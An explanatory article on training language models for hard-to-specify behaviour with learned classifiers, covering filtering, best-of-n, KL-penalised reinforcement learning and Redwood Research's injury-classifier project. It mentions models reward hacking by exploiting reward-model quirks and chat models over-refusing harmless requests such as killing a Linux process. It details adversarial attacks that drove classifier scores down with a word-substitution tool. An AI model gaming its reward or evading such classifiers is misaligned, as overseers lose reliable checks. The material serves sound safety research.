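# Training language models on hard-to-specify behaviour with learned classifiers and filtered feedback

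## Behaviour that people can recognise but not define

Developers often want a language model to behave in ways that almost anyone can recognise but nobody can write down as a rule, such as telling a story in which no one gets hurt, refusing politely, or writing a good poem. They usually collect human judgements of the model's outputs and train a second model, called a classifier, to predict those judgements. They can then use the predictions in place of human judgements to block the first model's outputs, choose the text it learns from, or reward it during training. Developers disagree about which of these uses works best.

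Take a model that continues stories and must never add an injury to one. Suppose the story so far runs:

> Mara steadied the ladder while her brother climbed towards the roof. Halfway up he asked her not to let go. Then her phone rang, and she reached for it with both hands.

Here are two possible next sentences.

> It was her boss, and the new deadline was killing him.

> She has never forgiven herself for taking that call.

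Most readers will find the first harmless and will understand from the second that the brother fell. A list of forbidden words would flag "killing" in the first and miss the injury in the second. A longer list would not help, because the second sentence implies an injury only in context. After a story about a missed job offer, the same sentence would not suggest that anyone was hurt. A formal rule would therefore have to account for the whole passage and include facts about ladders, gravity and the things people blame themselves for, and just as much about swords and poison.

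Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, faced this problem when it built an injury classifier for fan fiction. In *Adversarial training for high-stakes reliability*, Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022) found some word patterns that helped. For example, "sliced" near a weapon word such as "sword", with no food word such as "bread" nearby, strongly suggested an injury. But they used these patterns only to choose passages to show people. They gave those people a definition of injury that included illness and death. The injury had to be at least as bad as a bruise or a cut, and it had to have begun by the end of the new sentence. The definition still relied on "the most natural interpretation of the text", which nobody knows how to turn into a rule.

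People could still apply it. Two labellers judged each of about 100,000 ordinary passages and disagreed on 0.391% of them. Disagreement rose to 10.2% on passages that contractors had written to fool the classifier, so people also recognise the behaviour less reliably when someone deliberately looks for hard cases.

A behaviour is hard to specify when people who see an output can tell with fair agreement whether it shows the behaviour, but nobody can write a program that gives the same results. The term follows Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), who wrote in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* of goals that are "complex, poorly-defined, or hard to specify". They wanted a method for tasks where people can recognise the right behaviour but not necessarily demonstrate it. One of their examples is a robot scrambling an egg. It is not clear how to express this task as a function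 of the robot's sensors, but a person watching can see whether the robot is making progress. They also taught a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback.

The definition covers different kinds of goals. Whether a sentence describes someone being injured is close to a yes-or-no question. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of choosing the better of two poems about an optimistic goldfish, which is a matter of degree and taste, and two sensible readers may never agree. Evidence that a classifier can answer the first kind of question does not necessarily apply to the second.

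### Tasks that a program can check

Other tasks can be checked by a short program. In one of Lambert's examples, a model has to write a function that returns the nth Fibonacci number. A unit test, a short program that runs the function on cases with known answers, checks that positions 0, 1 and 10 give 0, 1 and 55. The model gets a reward of 1 if every check passes and 0 otherwise. For a sum, a program can extract the final number from the answer and compare it with the right one. But no short program judges whether an explanation of opportunity cost is clear, complete and helpful to a student, so somebody has to judge it.

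Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, also distinguishes training against a learned judge from training against a program. Much of the recent progress in mathematics and code came from training against programs. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) explains that open-ended writing has no such checker, and that models developers optimise without one tend to produce fluent, low-quality text, now widely known as "AI slop".

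Program-based checks are also imperfect, because a program checks only what its author thought of. Verma, who trained almost entirely on rewards from programs, reports a run in which the reward rose for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. But a program takes very little compute to run and gives the same result each time it checks the same output.

### Generator, labels, classifier, threshold

The generator is the language model whose outputs the developer wants to shape. For the ladder story, it proposes the next sentence. People read a sample of its proposals, each with the story that leads up to it, and label them injurious or harmless. The classifier learns from these labels to estimate the probability that a text has a given property, in this case that the new sentence introduces an injury. This estimate is called the score, and the developer sets a threshold above which the system treats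 a text as unacceptable. In the simplest arrangement, rejection sampling, the system draws sentences from the generator until it gets one whose score does not exceed the threshold.

A classifier produces a false negative if it accepts the sentence about the call Mara regrets, and a false positive if it rejects the one about the deadline. Its false negative rate is the share of unacceptable texts that it accepts, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable texts that it rejects. Suppose the generator writes 1,000 sentences, of which 20 injure somebody. If the classifier accepts 1 of those 20 and rejects 196 of the 980 harmless ones, its false negative rate is 5% and its false positive rate is 20%. Lowering the threshold reduces the false negative rate and raises the false positive rate.

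The right balance depends on the task. When the generator can simply try again, a false positive only means producing another output, so a developer can tolerate many of them. A system that answers questions can tolerate fewer, and even one that has learned from human judgements can still make the same mistakes as a word list. Lambert recalls chat models in 2023 that refused to explain how to kill a Linux process (stop a program) because they read too much into the word "kill". Lambert attributes this partly to training and partly to deployment settings, such as the standing instructions given to the model.

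A classifier can also fail under attack. An adversarial example is an input deliberately designed to make a classifier get it wrong, and a classifier with a very low error rate on ordinary text may still be vulnerable to many of them.

Even if people judge better than the classifier does, there are too many outputs for them to review. Ziegler and colleagues estimate that a developer might pay people to look closely at a few tens of thousands of outputs during training, but could not do the same for hundreds of millions once the system is in use. Lambert puts the cost of a single human preference judgement at about a dollar or more in 2026, so a hundred million judgements would cost about a hundred million dollars or more. A judgement from a strong language model costs less than a cent.

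Training also requires many judgments. Christiano and colleagues ruled out using people directly as the source of reward because their systems needed hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. With a learned reward model, people had to comment on less than 1% of what the system did. Human feedback is even scarcer where only experts can judge. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, trained models to write short stories and plans for research experiments. They found that training directly on expert scores took on the order of 100,000 scored samples, more than a panel of human experts would read. The scores in their study came from a stronger language model standing in for a human expert.

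### How developers train a language model

In pretraining, a model learns from a very large body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or part of one. The resulting model continues text rather than answering questions. When Lambert gave Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base the opening "The president of the united states in 2006 was", it named George W. Bush and then went on to internet gambling law and the rights of plant breeders.

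Fine-tuning continues the same kind of training on a much smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers, until the model's output follows their form. The examples show the model what to write, token by token.

In reinforcement learning, the model (called the policy at this stage) writes its own answers, something scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. Because each score applies to a whole answer, and some scores are low, the model can also learn what to avoid.

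When no program can score outputs, developers use a reward model, which learns to score them as people would, usually from many examples of a person choosing the better of two answers. The injury classifier could also supply the scores, with a high reward for a low estimated chance of injury. A grader is a language model prompted or further trained to judge outputs, and it usually reasons in words before giving a score. In Ye and Benton's story-writing experiment, the stand-in expert discussed a story's merits at length and then marked it out of 100. When it marked the same story repeatedly, its marks had a standard deviation of four or five points.

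Each of these is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the judgement people care about. Over-optimisation is the stage at which the proxy score keeps rising while actual quality falls. Ye and Benton saw it begin within a few hundred training steps when a model trained against an unimproved grader of roughly its own strength.

By then the model is often reward hacking, which means earning a high reward without doing what the task was meant to require. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a textbook, presents this as a danger of hand-written reward functions and as one reason to learn the reward from human comparisons instead. Learned rewards can be exploited too. Lambert mentions models that repeat rare tokens because a quirk of the reward model gives them high scores. To limit the damage, developers commonly subtract a penalty from the reward. The penalty grows with KL divergence, which here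 measures how far the model's output probabilities have moved from those it started with.

### Where the judgement can enter

Developers can apply a classifier's verdict to a model's outputs, its training text or its reward. They already intervene at all three points. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes developers filtering harmful content out of training data, using reinforcement learning to reward and penalise outputs, and adding filters to finished products to block harmful inputs or outputs. A company can do all three at once, but people disagree about which it should rely on most.

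Ziegler and colleagues used the classifier to filter the model's outputs. They were concerned with settings where a single failure could be catastrophic, and a developer can make a filter as strict as the quality of the writing allows. Filtering does not change the generator, so the generator cannot adapt to the classifier. The drawback is that the generator is still as likely to write about injuries, and anyone who runs it without the filter will see that text.

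Developers can act on the training text itself, since a model that never learned to imitate bad text has less to unlearn. The crudest method is to remove the bad text. Tomasz Korbak and colleagues argued in 2023 for conditional training, a subtler method in which the model trains on everything, with each passage marked as good or bad, and users ask only for the good kind. With either method, a developer who finds a flaw in the classifier after pretraining cannot cheaply start again, because pretraining takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips.

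Christiano and colleagues trained a reward model on human judgements, and much of the field followed them. Lambert's book explains why at length, and *Aligning Autoresearch* aims to apply the approach to prose with a learned reward that recognises expert writing. Training against a learned reward changes the generator itself, so its outputs should not need filtering when it is used. However, such strong optimisation can also train the generator to exploit the reward model's errors.

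Wherever the judgement is used, a developer also has to decide whether the standard is learned or written. A classifier infers a learned standard from labelled examples. A written standard is a rubric, a list of criteria that a grader uses to score an output. One rubric that Lambert reproduces, for a request to suggest artefacts for a museum exhibit, requires exactly five distinct artefacts, which a program could almost check by counting. It also requires engaging language that stimulates curiosity, which a program could not check that way. The best-known precedent for the written approach is Constitutional AI, which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022. A model revises its own answers according to written principles. A model then uses such principles to choose the better of two answers, and these choices provide the comparisons for reinforcement learning.

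The two forms are similar, since Redwood's labellers also worked from a written definition. The main difference is that in Redwood's case people interpreted the definition and a classifier learned from their judgements, while in the other form a language model interprets the definition directly.

One disagreement is over what to do when the classifier flags an answer during reinforcement learning. Screening leaves the answer out of the training update, while a penalty keeps it in with a lower reward, so the model learns to steer away from it. A penalty gives the model more information, but some of it is about how to avoid being flagged, which the model can do either by writing harmless stories or by describing injuries that the classifier misses.

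The other disagreement is about whether a score remains reliable once a model has been selected or trained on it. Lambert regards over-optimisation as unavoidable whenever the reward is a learned model. Ye and Benton treat it as manageable by stopping when it appears, collecting fresh expert judgements, updating the proxy and then continuing. The question also applies to filtering. The classifier scored every injury that gets past the filter as safe, so its scores can't help find the remaining failures.

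## How filtering and reward change what a model is likely to write

The share of drafts that the classifier accepts determines how much a filter changes what reaches a reader. This share also matters when developers use the classifier as a reward.

### The filtered distribution

Write x for the prompt (the story so far) and y for a possible next sentence. The generator gives y the probability p(y|x). Let a(x,y) be 1 if the classifier accepts the sentence and 0 if it rejects it. The chance that a random draft passes is the acceptance rate:

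> Z(x) = the sum of p(y|x) a(x,y) over all y

The sentence that finally comes out of rejection sampling follows the generator's own probabilities, restricted to accepted sentences and scaled up so that they add to 1:

> q(y|x) = p(y|x) a(x,y) / Z(x)

This filtered distribution gives rejected sentences a probability of zero and makes every accepted sentence more likely by the same factor, 1/Z(x). If one accepted sentence was three times as likely as another before filtering, it still is afterwards.

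Each draft passes with probability Z(x), so the system needs 1/Z(x) draws on average. The KL divergence of q from p is the average of log(q/p) over sentences drawn from q. That ratio is 1/Z(x) for every sentence q can produce, which leaves nothing to average:

> KL(q‖p) = −log Z(x)

So the divergence is the logarithm (natural, here and below) of the average number of draws. A filter that needs 200 draws on average gives a divergence of log 200, or about 5.3.

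Of all distributions that produce only accepted sentences, q is the closest to p in KL divergence. For any such distribution s, KL(s‖p) = KL(s‖q) − log Z, because p equals Z times q on accepted sentences. The first term is never negative and is zero only when s = q, while log Z does not depend on s. Kim, Thonet and colleagues (2024) therefore treat q as the ideal result for any method that must satisfy a strict constraint, in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models*.

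### Why failures gather on a few prompts

The filter enforces the classifier's verdict, which is sometimes wrong. Let b be the share of the generator's drafts that are truly bad, f the false negative rate and g the false positive rate. A share bf of all drafts is bad and passes anyway. A share (1 − b)(1 − g) is good and passes. Together they make up Z, and the failure rate after filtering is

> bf / (bf + (1 − b)(1 − g))

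This example uses two invented prompts and a classifier with f = 0.1% and g = 25%. In the first prompt, Mara and her brother are choosing paint in a shop, and somebody is injured in 2% of the drafts. In the second, her brother has already slipped from the top of a ladder above a stone patio, and somebody is injured in 99% of the drafts.

| | Paint shop | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| Bad drafts (b) | 2% | 99% |
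| Acceptance rate (Z) | 73.5% | 0.85% |
| Average draws (1/Z) | 1.4 | 118 |
| KL divergence (−log Z) | 0.31 | 4.8 |
| Bad among accepted | 1 in 37,000 | 12% |

The classifier is equally accurate on both prompts, and on each the filter divides the odds of a bad sentence by (1 − g)/f, which is 750. In the paint shop, the odds start at 1 to 49, so dividing them by 750 makes an injury very rare. At the fall, they start at 99 to 1, and the same division leaves them at about 1 to 7.6. The classifier has about 118 chances to make a mistake there, and the system stops at the first draft it accepts, even if that draft is bad.

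An average over many prompts hides this. If one prompt in a thousand resembles the fall and the rest resemble the paint shop, only about 1 output in 7,000 is bad overall, but roughly 80% of the bad outputs come from the prompts that resemble the fall.

A long run of rejections is thus a warning that a system can use, for example by giving up after 20 drafts. At the fall, it would then return nothing 84% of the time, and the chance that it returns an injury would drop from 12% to about 2%. Any sentence it returned would still be as likely to be bad as before. The warning also fails when the classifier often misses bad drafts in one kind of scene. If it misses a tenth of the injuries at the fall instead of a thousandth, the system accepts a draft after only about nine tries, and 93% of what it returns is bad.

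Filtering also makes the accepted, harmless sentences more likely. With a factor of 118, a sentence that had one chance in 10,000 under the generator now appears about once in 85 outputs. At the fall, the accepted sentences are likely to be ones that avoid the scene, such as one in which the brother wakes up in bed. A filter can therefore produce odd stories even when it leaves the relative probabilities of accepted sentences unchanged.

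### Taking the best of n drafts

Some systems use best-of-n, which draws a fixed number of drafts, n, scores them all and returns the one with the highest score. The amount of computation is predictable, but the method returns a draft even when none is acceptable. With n = 16, all the drafts at the fall contain an injury about 85% of the time, and in those cases even a perfect classifier can only pick a draft with an injury.

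To see how far best-of-n moves the output, rank all possible sentences by score. Let u be the chance that a random draft scores no higher than a given sentence. For a single draft, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1. For the highest of n drafts it has density nuⁿ⁻¹, and the average of log(nuⁿ⁻¹) under that density is

> log n − (n − 1)/n

For n = 16 this comes to about 1.8. *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) proved that the formula is only an upper bound on the KL divergence, though many papers had used it as the exact value. Its counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one good and one bad. Best-of-n returns the bad one with probability 1/2ⁿ, so the true divergence never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, while the formula grows without limit as n increases. Log 2 is also −log Z for a filter that accepts half of all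 drafts, and best-of-n with a yes-or-no score approaches that filter as n grows. The formula is nearly exact when the same output is unlikely to appear twice among the n drafts, as with long passages of text.

### Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty

When developers subtract a KL penalty from the reward, training looks for the policy π that maximises

> average reward under π − β KL(π‖p)

where β sets how much a departure from the original generator costs. The best possible policy has a known form:

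> π\*(y|x) = p(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / C(x)

Here r is the reward and C(x) is the constant that makes the probabilities add to 1. Substituting π\* into the definition of KL divergence shows that the objective equals β log C(x) − β KL(π‖π\*) for any policy π. Only the second term depends on π, and it is largest when π equals π\*, so π\* maximises the objective. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, interprets the formula as Bayes's rule, with the generator as the prior belief and the exponentiated reward as the evidence.

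If the reward is 1 for sentences the classifier accepts and 0 for those it rejects, training multiplies the weight of accepted sentences by exp(1/β) and leaves the weight of rejected ones unchanged. As β approaches zero, that factor grows without limit, the rejected sentences' share of the probability falls toward zero, and π\* approaches q. *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher et al., 2025) proves this convergence, and *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (Dymetman, 2026) strengthens the result. In theory, then, filtering and rewarding with a small penalty lead to nearly the same distribution.

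At any β above zero they part company, and they do so most on the hard prompts. Under π\* the share of accepted sentences is

> Z exp(1/β) / (1 − Z + Z exp(1/β))

With β = 0.2, this gives an acceptance rate of 99.8% in the paint shop but only 56% at the fall. A filter outputs only accepted text in every case, but it needs more draws where acceptance is rare. The penalised policy is trained to trade acceptance against distance from the generator, and at the fall a high acceptance rate would require a large distance. Dymetman argues that developers should choose the share of accepted outputs they want and calculate β from it. Reaching 90% takes a β of 0.23 if the generator starts at 10%, and 0.45 if it starts at 50%.

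The link to filtering also depends on the reward being yes-or-no. If the reward is a graded score, shrinking β concentrates π\* on the highest-scoring sentences. Any fixed β still has a matching filter, though a softer one. *Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models via Intermediate Distribution Shaping* (2025) restates an old result that accepting each draft with probability exp((r − r_max)/β), where r_max is an upper limit on the reward, yields drafts that follow π\* exactly. When β is small, very few drafts pass.

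Setting β to exactly zero is different from letting it shrink. Without a penalty, every policy that writes only accepted sentences earns the full reward, including one that continues every story with "Mara nodded." *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization* (2026) proves that each of these policies is a stationary point, meaning that training on the reward does not move the model away from it. Kruszewski and colleagues note that some developers do drop the penalty.

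### Imitating the accepted outputs

A developer can avoid making 118 draws per sentence by collecting a set of accepted outputs once and fine-tuning the generator on them. Fine-tuning raises the average log-probability of its examples, and for examples drawn from q, that average is highest when the model equals q. A model that matched q exactly would write outputs the filter would accept on the first attempt.

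The model would also copy the rest of q. If the classifier passes dialogue more readily than description, the examples contain more dialogue, and the model learns to write more of it, just as it learns to spare the brother. The model also learns to repeat the classifier's mistakes, since 12% of the accepted sentences at the fall describe injuries.

The way a developer obtains accepted outputs also affects what a model learns from them. Kim and colleagues accepted 30-token texts only if they contained the word "amazing", which about one draft in 435 did. Asking for the word in the prompt made acceptance far more common, but the accepted texts were more alike and tended to have the word near the start. In texts generated without that request and then filtered, the word appeared more or less anywhere. A model fine-tuned on the prompted texts would also learn to place the word early and write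 more uniform texts.

Hard prompts also tend to disappear from the data. With 16 drafts per prompt, the paint-shop prompt yields about 12 accepted sentences, while the fall prompt yields none 87% of the time. If the developer pools all the accepted sentences, the model trains on more than 80 about paint shops for each one about a fall, even though it most needs to change how it responds to the fall prompts.

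Averaging within each prompt first corrects some of this imbalance. Let Z(x) be the acceptance rate for prompt x. The gradient of log Z(x), the direction of weight change that raises it fastest, equals the average gradient of log π(y|x) over accepted sentences drawn from the current model. Davis and Recht (2025), in *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?*, use this to show that such fine-tuning optimizes the logarithm of the acceptance rate, provided the developer keeps sampling until some sentences are accepted. The simplest reinforcement learning algorithm optimizes the rate itself. Going from 1% to 2% is worth as much as going from 50% to 100% when the objective is the logarithm, but only one fiftieth as much when it is the rate.

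With a fixed number of drafts, though, a prompt still contributes nothing if none of its drafts pass. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the method then optimises only an approximation to the logarithm, which improves with more drafts. On mathematical problems, the paper's version used extra attempts at test time up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Davis and Recht see no general reason to prefer the logarithm, since a flexible enough model would reach a 100% pass rate on every prompt under any of these objectives. The choice matters when the network's capacity is too limited for that, as is usually the case.

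### What a real network does with these targets

So far we have assumed that the model can produce any distribution. But a language model writes one token at a time, and to match q it would have to choose each token based on how many of the possible endings the classifier will accept. Kim and colleagues prove that this is impossible in general, assuming that some puzzles are much harder to solve than to check (the conjecture that P does not equal NP). For example, a generator might write a puzzle and then a guess at the answer, with a filter that accepts only correct guesses. A model that matched the filtered distribution would write only solvable puzzles, so it would have to determine that a puzzle had a solution before it finished writing the question.

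When a network cannot match the target distribution π\*, what it learns depends on how training measures its distance from the target. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty minimises KL(π‖π\*), which is large when the model writes things the target avoids but hardly rises when the model leaves out things the target includes. Fine-tuning on accepted outputs minimises KL(q‖π), where q is the distribution of those outputs, and this is large when the model leaves out things that q includes.

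Dymetman shows both effects in a model small enough to compute exactly. The model writes three-symbol sequences from a three-symbol alphabet, and the filter accepts a sequence if its first and last symbols match. The model's choice of the last symbol can depend only on the middle one, so it cannot copy the first. About 35% of the original generator's sequences pass. Training with a very small β raises that to nearly 100%, because the model repeats one symbol three times, and almost always the same symbol. The filtered distribution, q, gives about half its probability to sequences that this trained model almost never writes. The best imitation of q under the same restriction keeps much more of the variety, but only 39% of its sequences pass.

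The three-symbol toy is weak evidence about large models, but Kruszewski and colleagues found a similar loss of variety in a 7-billion-parameter model that writes mathematical proofs. They trained it using GRPO with no KL penalty, and the reward came from a program that checks each proof. The trained model did much better than the original on a single attempt, but the original did better when each had 16 attempts per problem. On one problem they examined closely, the trained model wrote the same proof 16 times. Because a program checked the proofs, errors by a learned classifier cannot explain the lost variety.

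*RL's Razor* (Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal, 2025) found that reinforcement learning with a yes-or-no reward keeps a model close to the original even without a KL penalty. On its science question task, training only on the model's own correct answers, resampled as it learned, kept the model about as close as GRPO did, while training on answers from an outside source moved it much further. This result is compatible with the previous one, although the two appear to conflict, because a model can stay closer to its starting point than one trained on outside text and still cover less than the filtered distribution would. The paper also proves that training converges to the closest policy that earns full reward, but the proof requires a family of policies in which any mixture of two members is also a member, and neural networks do not form such a family.

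Training also cannot change the probabilities of accepted and rejected sentences independently, because both depend on the same weights. *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* (2026) tests a penalty that applies only to changes in the relative probabilities of correct answers, leaving the model free to become more accurate. On mathematics, this penalty did better than an ordinary KL penalty of similar strength, but it could not keep the mix of correct answers fixed, because an update on one sequence changes the probabilities of others.

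Fine-tuning also never reduces a token's probability to exactly zero, so a trained model can still produce a sentence that the filter would reject. Kim and colleagues therefore train the generator towards q and still filter its output. In one test, stories with unhappy openings had to end with a sentence that a sentiment classifier scored above 0.98 for positivity. One in 200 drafts from the original generator passed. After training, 30.6% passed, so the system needed about three drafts per ending and still returned none that the classifier rejected. Whether readers would call those endings happy depends on how well the classifier matches their judgement.

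## The case for filtering outputs: stories without injuries

A filter can be no more reliable than its classifier, so people who favour filtering put most of their effort into the classifier. They leave the generator alone and set the threshold low enough to reject anything slightly doubtful. Then they look for bad outputs that the classifier still accepts and train it on those. Redwood Research tried this in 2021 and 2022, aiming to build a system that writes stories in which nobody is ever injured. It published its data and results, then a much less favourable account of those results a few months later.

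### The plan of 2021

*Redwood Research's current project* (Shlegeris, 2021) described a two-step plan. The team would first train a classifier on people's judgements and use it for rejection sampling. It would then train a single generator to write text that would pass the filter on the first attempt, probably by reinforcement learning with the classifier as the reward. The second step was meant to save the time spent on rejected drafts. Shlegeris also expected the second step's success to be easier to measure, because checking an output with a classifier costs far less than asking a person.

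Redwood's researchers used injuries as a stand-in for worse behaviour that a future system must never show, such as deceiving its makers. They assumed that the makers would have a slow but trustworthy way to judge any single action, such as asking a person to think hard about it, and would need a fast classifier to apply that judgement to every action. Shlegeris wanted this classifier to be conservative. It could reject many harmless outputs as long as the writing did not suffer, but it must never pass a harmful one. Shlegeris was unsure how literally to take "never", and suggested aiming for a level of reliability that would require inventing something new.

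Seven weeks into the work, the team's best classifier still accepted some obvious injuries. In one story, the narrator aims a gun at a man and pulls the trigger, and the classifier accepted the continuation "It had the effect that you'd expect." In another, the narrator runs across a room carrying a baby, and the classifier accepted "I dropped my baby as I ran."

Shlegeris did not count every miss as a failure. In one passage, priests aim deadly spells at a character called Fil, and the continuation mentions only that they succeeded. Smaller language models, including Redwood's generator, continued the story as if nothing had happened to Fil. Shlegeris took this as a sign that the models had not understood the sentence, and excluded the case because the project was about harm that a system causes knowingly. Shlegeris also acknowledged the counterargument that a cautious classifier should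 reject whatever it cannot follow. The 2022 paper made no such exception and counted every injury that the labellers found.

Fan fiction also included cases that the definition of injury did not clearly cover. Damage to skeletons and robots did not count, so the labellers had to ask whether harm to vampires and the Terminator, a cyborg, counted.

The paper by Ziegler and colleagues covers only the first step. By then Redwood's researchers had concluded that the second step would do little except reduce the computation needed to run the system. They thought ordinary reinforcement learning could make a generator about 99.9% reliable. The classifier could then share the generator's network and filter out the remaining failures with very little extra computation, though they did not build this system.

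### The generator, the classifier and the labels

Each example, or snippet, consists of three sentences from a story on fanfiction.net and one new sentence. Redwood fine-tuned the generator, a GPT-Neo model with 2.7 billion parameters, on fan fiction to write the new sentence. The classifier, a DeBERTa model with 304 million parameters, reads all four sentences.

Contractors answered "Yes", "No" or "Unsure" for each snippet, and the team trained the classifier to treat "Unsure" as "Yes". Of the more than 100 contractors, 25 supplied over 95% of the labels. Because injuries are rare in ordinary fan fiction, the team chose training stories that were likely to contain them and repeated the injurious snippets up to five times. The team did not select the test stories this way. The table gives the number of snippets in each dataset, with the injurious share in brackets. Developers use the validation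 snippets to compare versions of a model before the final test.

| Source of snippets | Training | Validation | Test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stories with generated endings | 166,210 (10%) | 102,297 (5%) | 100,033 (2.4%) |
| Attacks written by hand | 1,492 (46%) | 253 (47%) | none |
| Machine paraphrases of attacks | 12,514 (21%) | 1,734 (23%) | none |
| Attacks written with a tool | 4,904 (62%) | 1,513 (67%) | 1,584 (84%) |

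An early mistake made the generator narrower than the team intended. They fine-tuned it on the first part of an alphabetical archive, much of which was about Alex Rider, a teenage spy. When a character in a story asked the narrator's name, the generator's reply was "Alex" about 70% of the time. In *Training for Very High Reliability with Daniel Ziegler*, Filan asked Ziegler, the paper's first author, whether this had affected the results. Ziegler thought it might have, because the test may cover only a narrow range of injuries and because a filter can more easily maintain the quality of a generator that already writes badly.

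### How strict the filter could be

A classifier that rejects everything never lets an injury through, so the team had to decide how much quality to give up. They measured quality by showing people two sentences for the same prompt, one filtered and one unfiltered, and asking which was better. A tie counted as half a win, so the filtered sentence would win 50% of the time if filtering made no difference. For each classifier, the team chose the lowest threshold at which the filtered output still won more than 48% of comparisons. To be safe, they applied the 48% limit to the lower end of the 95% confidence interval.

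Contractors compared between 4 and 100 pairs of unfiltered sentences for each prompt. The team then used these comparisons to calculate how a filter would have performed if it had let through only sentences scoring below a given threshold, so they did not need new judgements for each threshold.

The chosen thresholds were between 0.17% and 0.21%, so a sentence passed only if the classifier estimated the chance of an injury at less than about 1 in 500. At these thresholds, the classifiers rejected roughly a quarter of harmless test sentences. In use, they rejected between 50% and 60% of all drafts, because prompts likely to lead to injuries needed the most attempts. The system generated about 2 to 2.5 sentences for each one it kept.

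Filtering reduced quality only slightly. When the team compared filtered and unfiltered sentences on 5,000 prompts, the filtered ones won 49.2% to 49.6% of the time, depending on the classifier, with a margin of error of about 0.7 percentage points.

Those averages include many comparisons that the filter could not affect. As Shlegeris had pointed out, when the unfiltered sentence would have passed the filter anyway, the two sentences are interchangeable and each should win half the time. Only the other comparisons, about a quarter of the total, can move the result away from 50%. The final classifier's 49.4% therefore means that the filtered sentence won roughly 48% of the comparisons in which the filter would have rejected the unfiltered one. That is still a small loss, although the margin of error for this smaller group is two or three points.

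The final classifier rejected all 100 drafts for about a dozen of the 5,000 prompts, so the filter returned nothing for them. Most of these stories had already turned violent or medical, but another classifier also rejected every draft for a fishing trip and for a potion recipe with stewed unicorn hair.

Stories may be an unusually easy case for a strict filter. Filan pointed out that many continuations of a story are about equally good, whereas winning at Go requires much more precise choices. Ziegler agreed, and guessed that the same caution would reduce performance more on tasks like Go. The quality test also covered only the next sentence, and Ziegler expected a longer story to become boring if the filter kept removing every hint of injury. Surge AI, which supplied labellers for the project, warned that a filter that misses almost nothing is not much help if its false positives reduce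 the text to "an incoherent jumble".

### Three rounds of attack

A low threshold catches any injury that the classifier scores as even slightly suspicious, but misses those it scores as almost certainly harmless. To find those, the team used adversarial training, which means making adversarial examples, adding them to the training data and retraining the classifier.

In the first round, contractors wrote snippets by hand on a web page that showed the classifier's score. They could submit a snippet once its score fell below 5%, as long as they still believed it described an injury.

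For the second round, the team used GPT-3 to paraphrase these snippets with new names and details. They discarded every paraphrase the classifier rejected, continued until they had five to ten accepted versions of each snippet, and sent those to the labellers. Only 21% of the paraphrases used in training were injurious. Most had lost the injury, so the classifier had correctly accepted them.

In the third round, contractors edited injurious snippets with a purpose-built tool. When they clicked on a word, the tool listed replacements ranked by how much each would lower the classifier's score. It also highlighted the words likely to affect the score most. Ziegler and colleagues reproduce one session, which began with a snippet whose narrator expects to search over a hundred bodies in a ruined building. The classifier gave the snippet a 67% chance of being injurious. After 23 minutes of substitutions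 and manual edits, the score was 0.2%. By then the bodies were "mummified rotting bodies" and the prose was very odd.

The team compared four classifiers. The baseline was trained without adversarial examples, and each of the other three was trained with the examples from one more round of attacks. All four training sets had 166,210 snippets, because the team removed an ordinary snippet for every adversarial one it added. It trained 25 versions of each classifier with different settings and kept the best.

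### What the attacks improved

Adversarial training made no measurable difference on ordinary stories. People had labelled 2,447 of the 100,033 test snippets injurious. Three of the four classifiers, including the baseline and the final one, missed two of these, and the fourth missed three.

The team estimated that an injury would reach a reader in about 1 sentence in 33,000 with the baseline and 1 in 45,000 with the final classifier. These estimates allow for hard prompts giving a filter more chances to fail, but there were so few misses that the difference could easily be chance. Without any filter, the figure was about 1 in 40, so the baseline, an ordinary classifier with a very strict threshold, had cut injuries about 800-fold before anyone attacked it.

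Together, the four classifiers missed only four different snippets, most of them ambiguous. In one, Storm tells Logan that he didn't look so good the last time they met, which could mean that he was hurt, ill or drunk. The researchers considered only one snippet clearly injurious, because it mentions a new character who has died, and the final classifier caught it. Because of a misunderstanding with a vendor, the people who labelled the test set could not answer "Unsure", so they had to label borderline cases as either injurious or not.

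Adversarial training did make the classifier harder to fool deliberately. Over 14 days, contractors used the tool to attack all four classifiers, without knowing which one they faced each day. A successful attack took an average of 13 minutes against the baseline and 26 minutes against the final classifier. In a smaller experiment without the tool, the times were 20 and 44 minutes. Ziegler and colleagues wrote in their conference abstract that the time without the tool had tripled, but the figures in the full paper show that it increased by a factor of 2.2 (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 3.5).

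The final classifier also rejected most of the snippets that had fooled the earlier ones. Snippets that fooled the final classifier usually fooled the earlier ones too, which suggests that the extra training removed some weaknesses without adding many new ones.

The attacks that still succeeded seemed a little milder. One researcher rated ten successful snippets per classifier from 1 (no injury) to 10 (the most severe specific injury), without knowing which classifier each had fooled. The average rating was somewhat lower for classifiers that had trained on more kinds of attack. In the worst snippet that fooled the baseline, a character has lost a hand, and a companion says of the remaining one, "It's your only one!" In the worst snippet that fooled the final classifier, a girl who has just died meets her father in the afterlife, so the reader can infer that he had died too. This evidence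 is weak because it comes from one person's ratings of 40 snippets, and it also depends on what the contractors chose to write.

### Redwood's reassessment

Redwood had hoped for a system that, as far as anyone could tell, never produced an injury. In September 2022 Ziegler, who posts on the forum LessWrong as dmz, revisited the project in *Takeaways from our robust injury classifier project* (dmz, 2022). He wrote that the system "fell well short of that target" and that Redwood's earlier announcement had been too positive.

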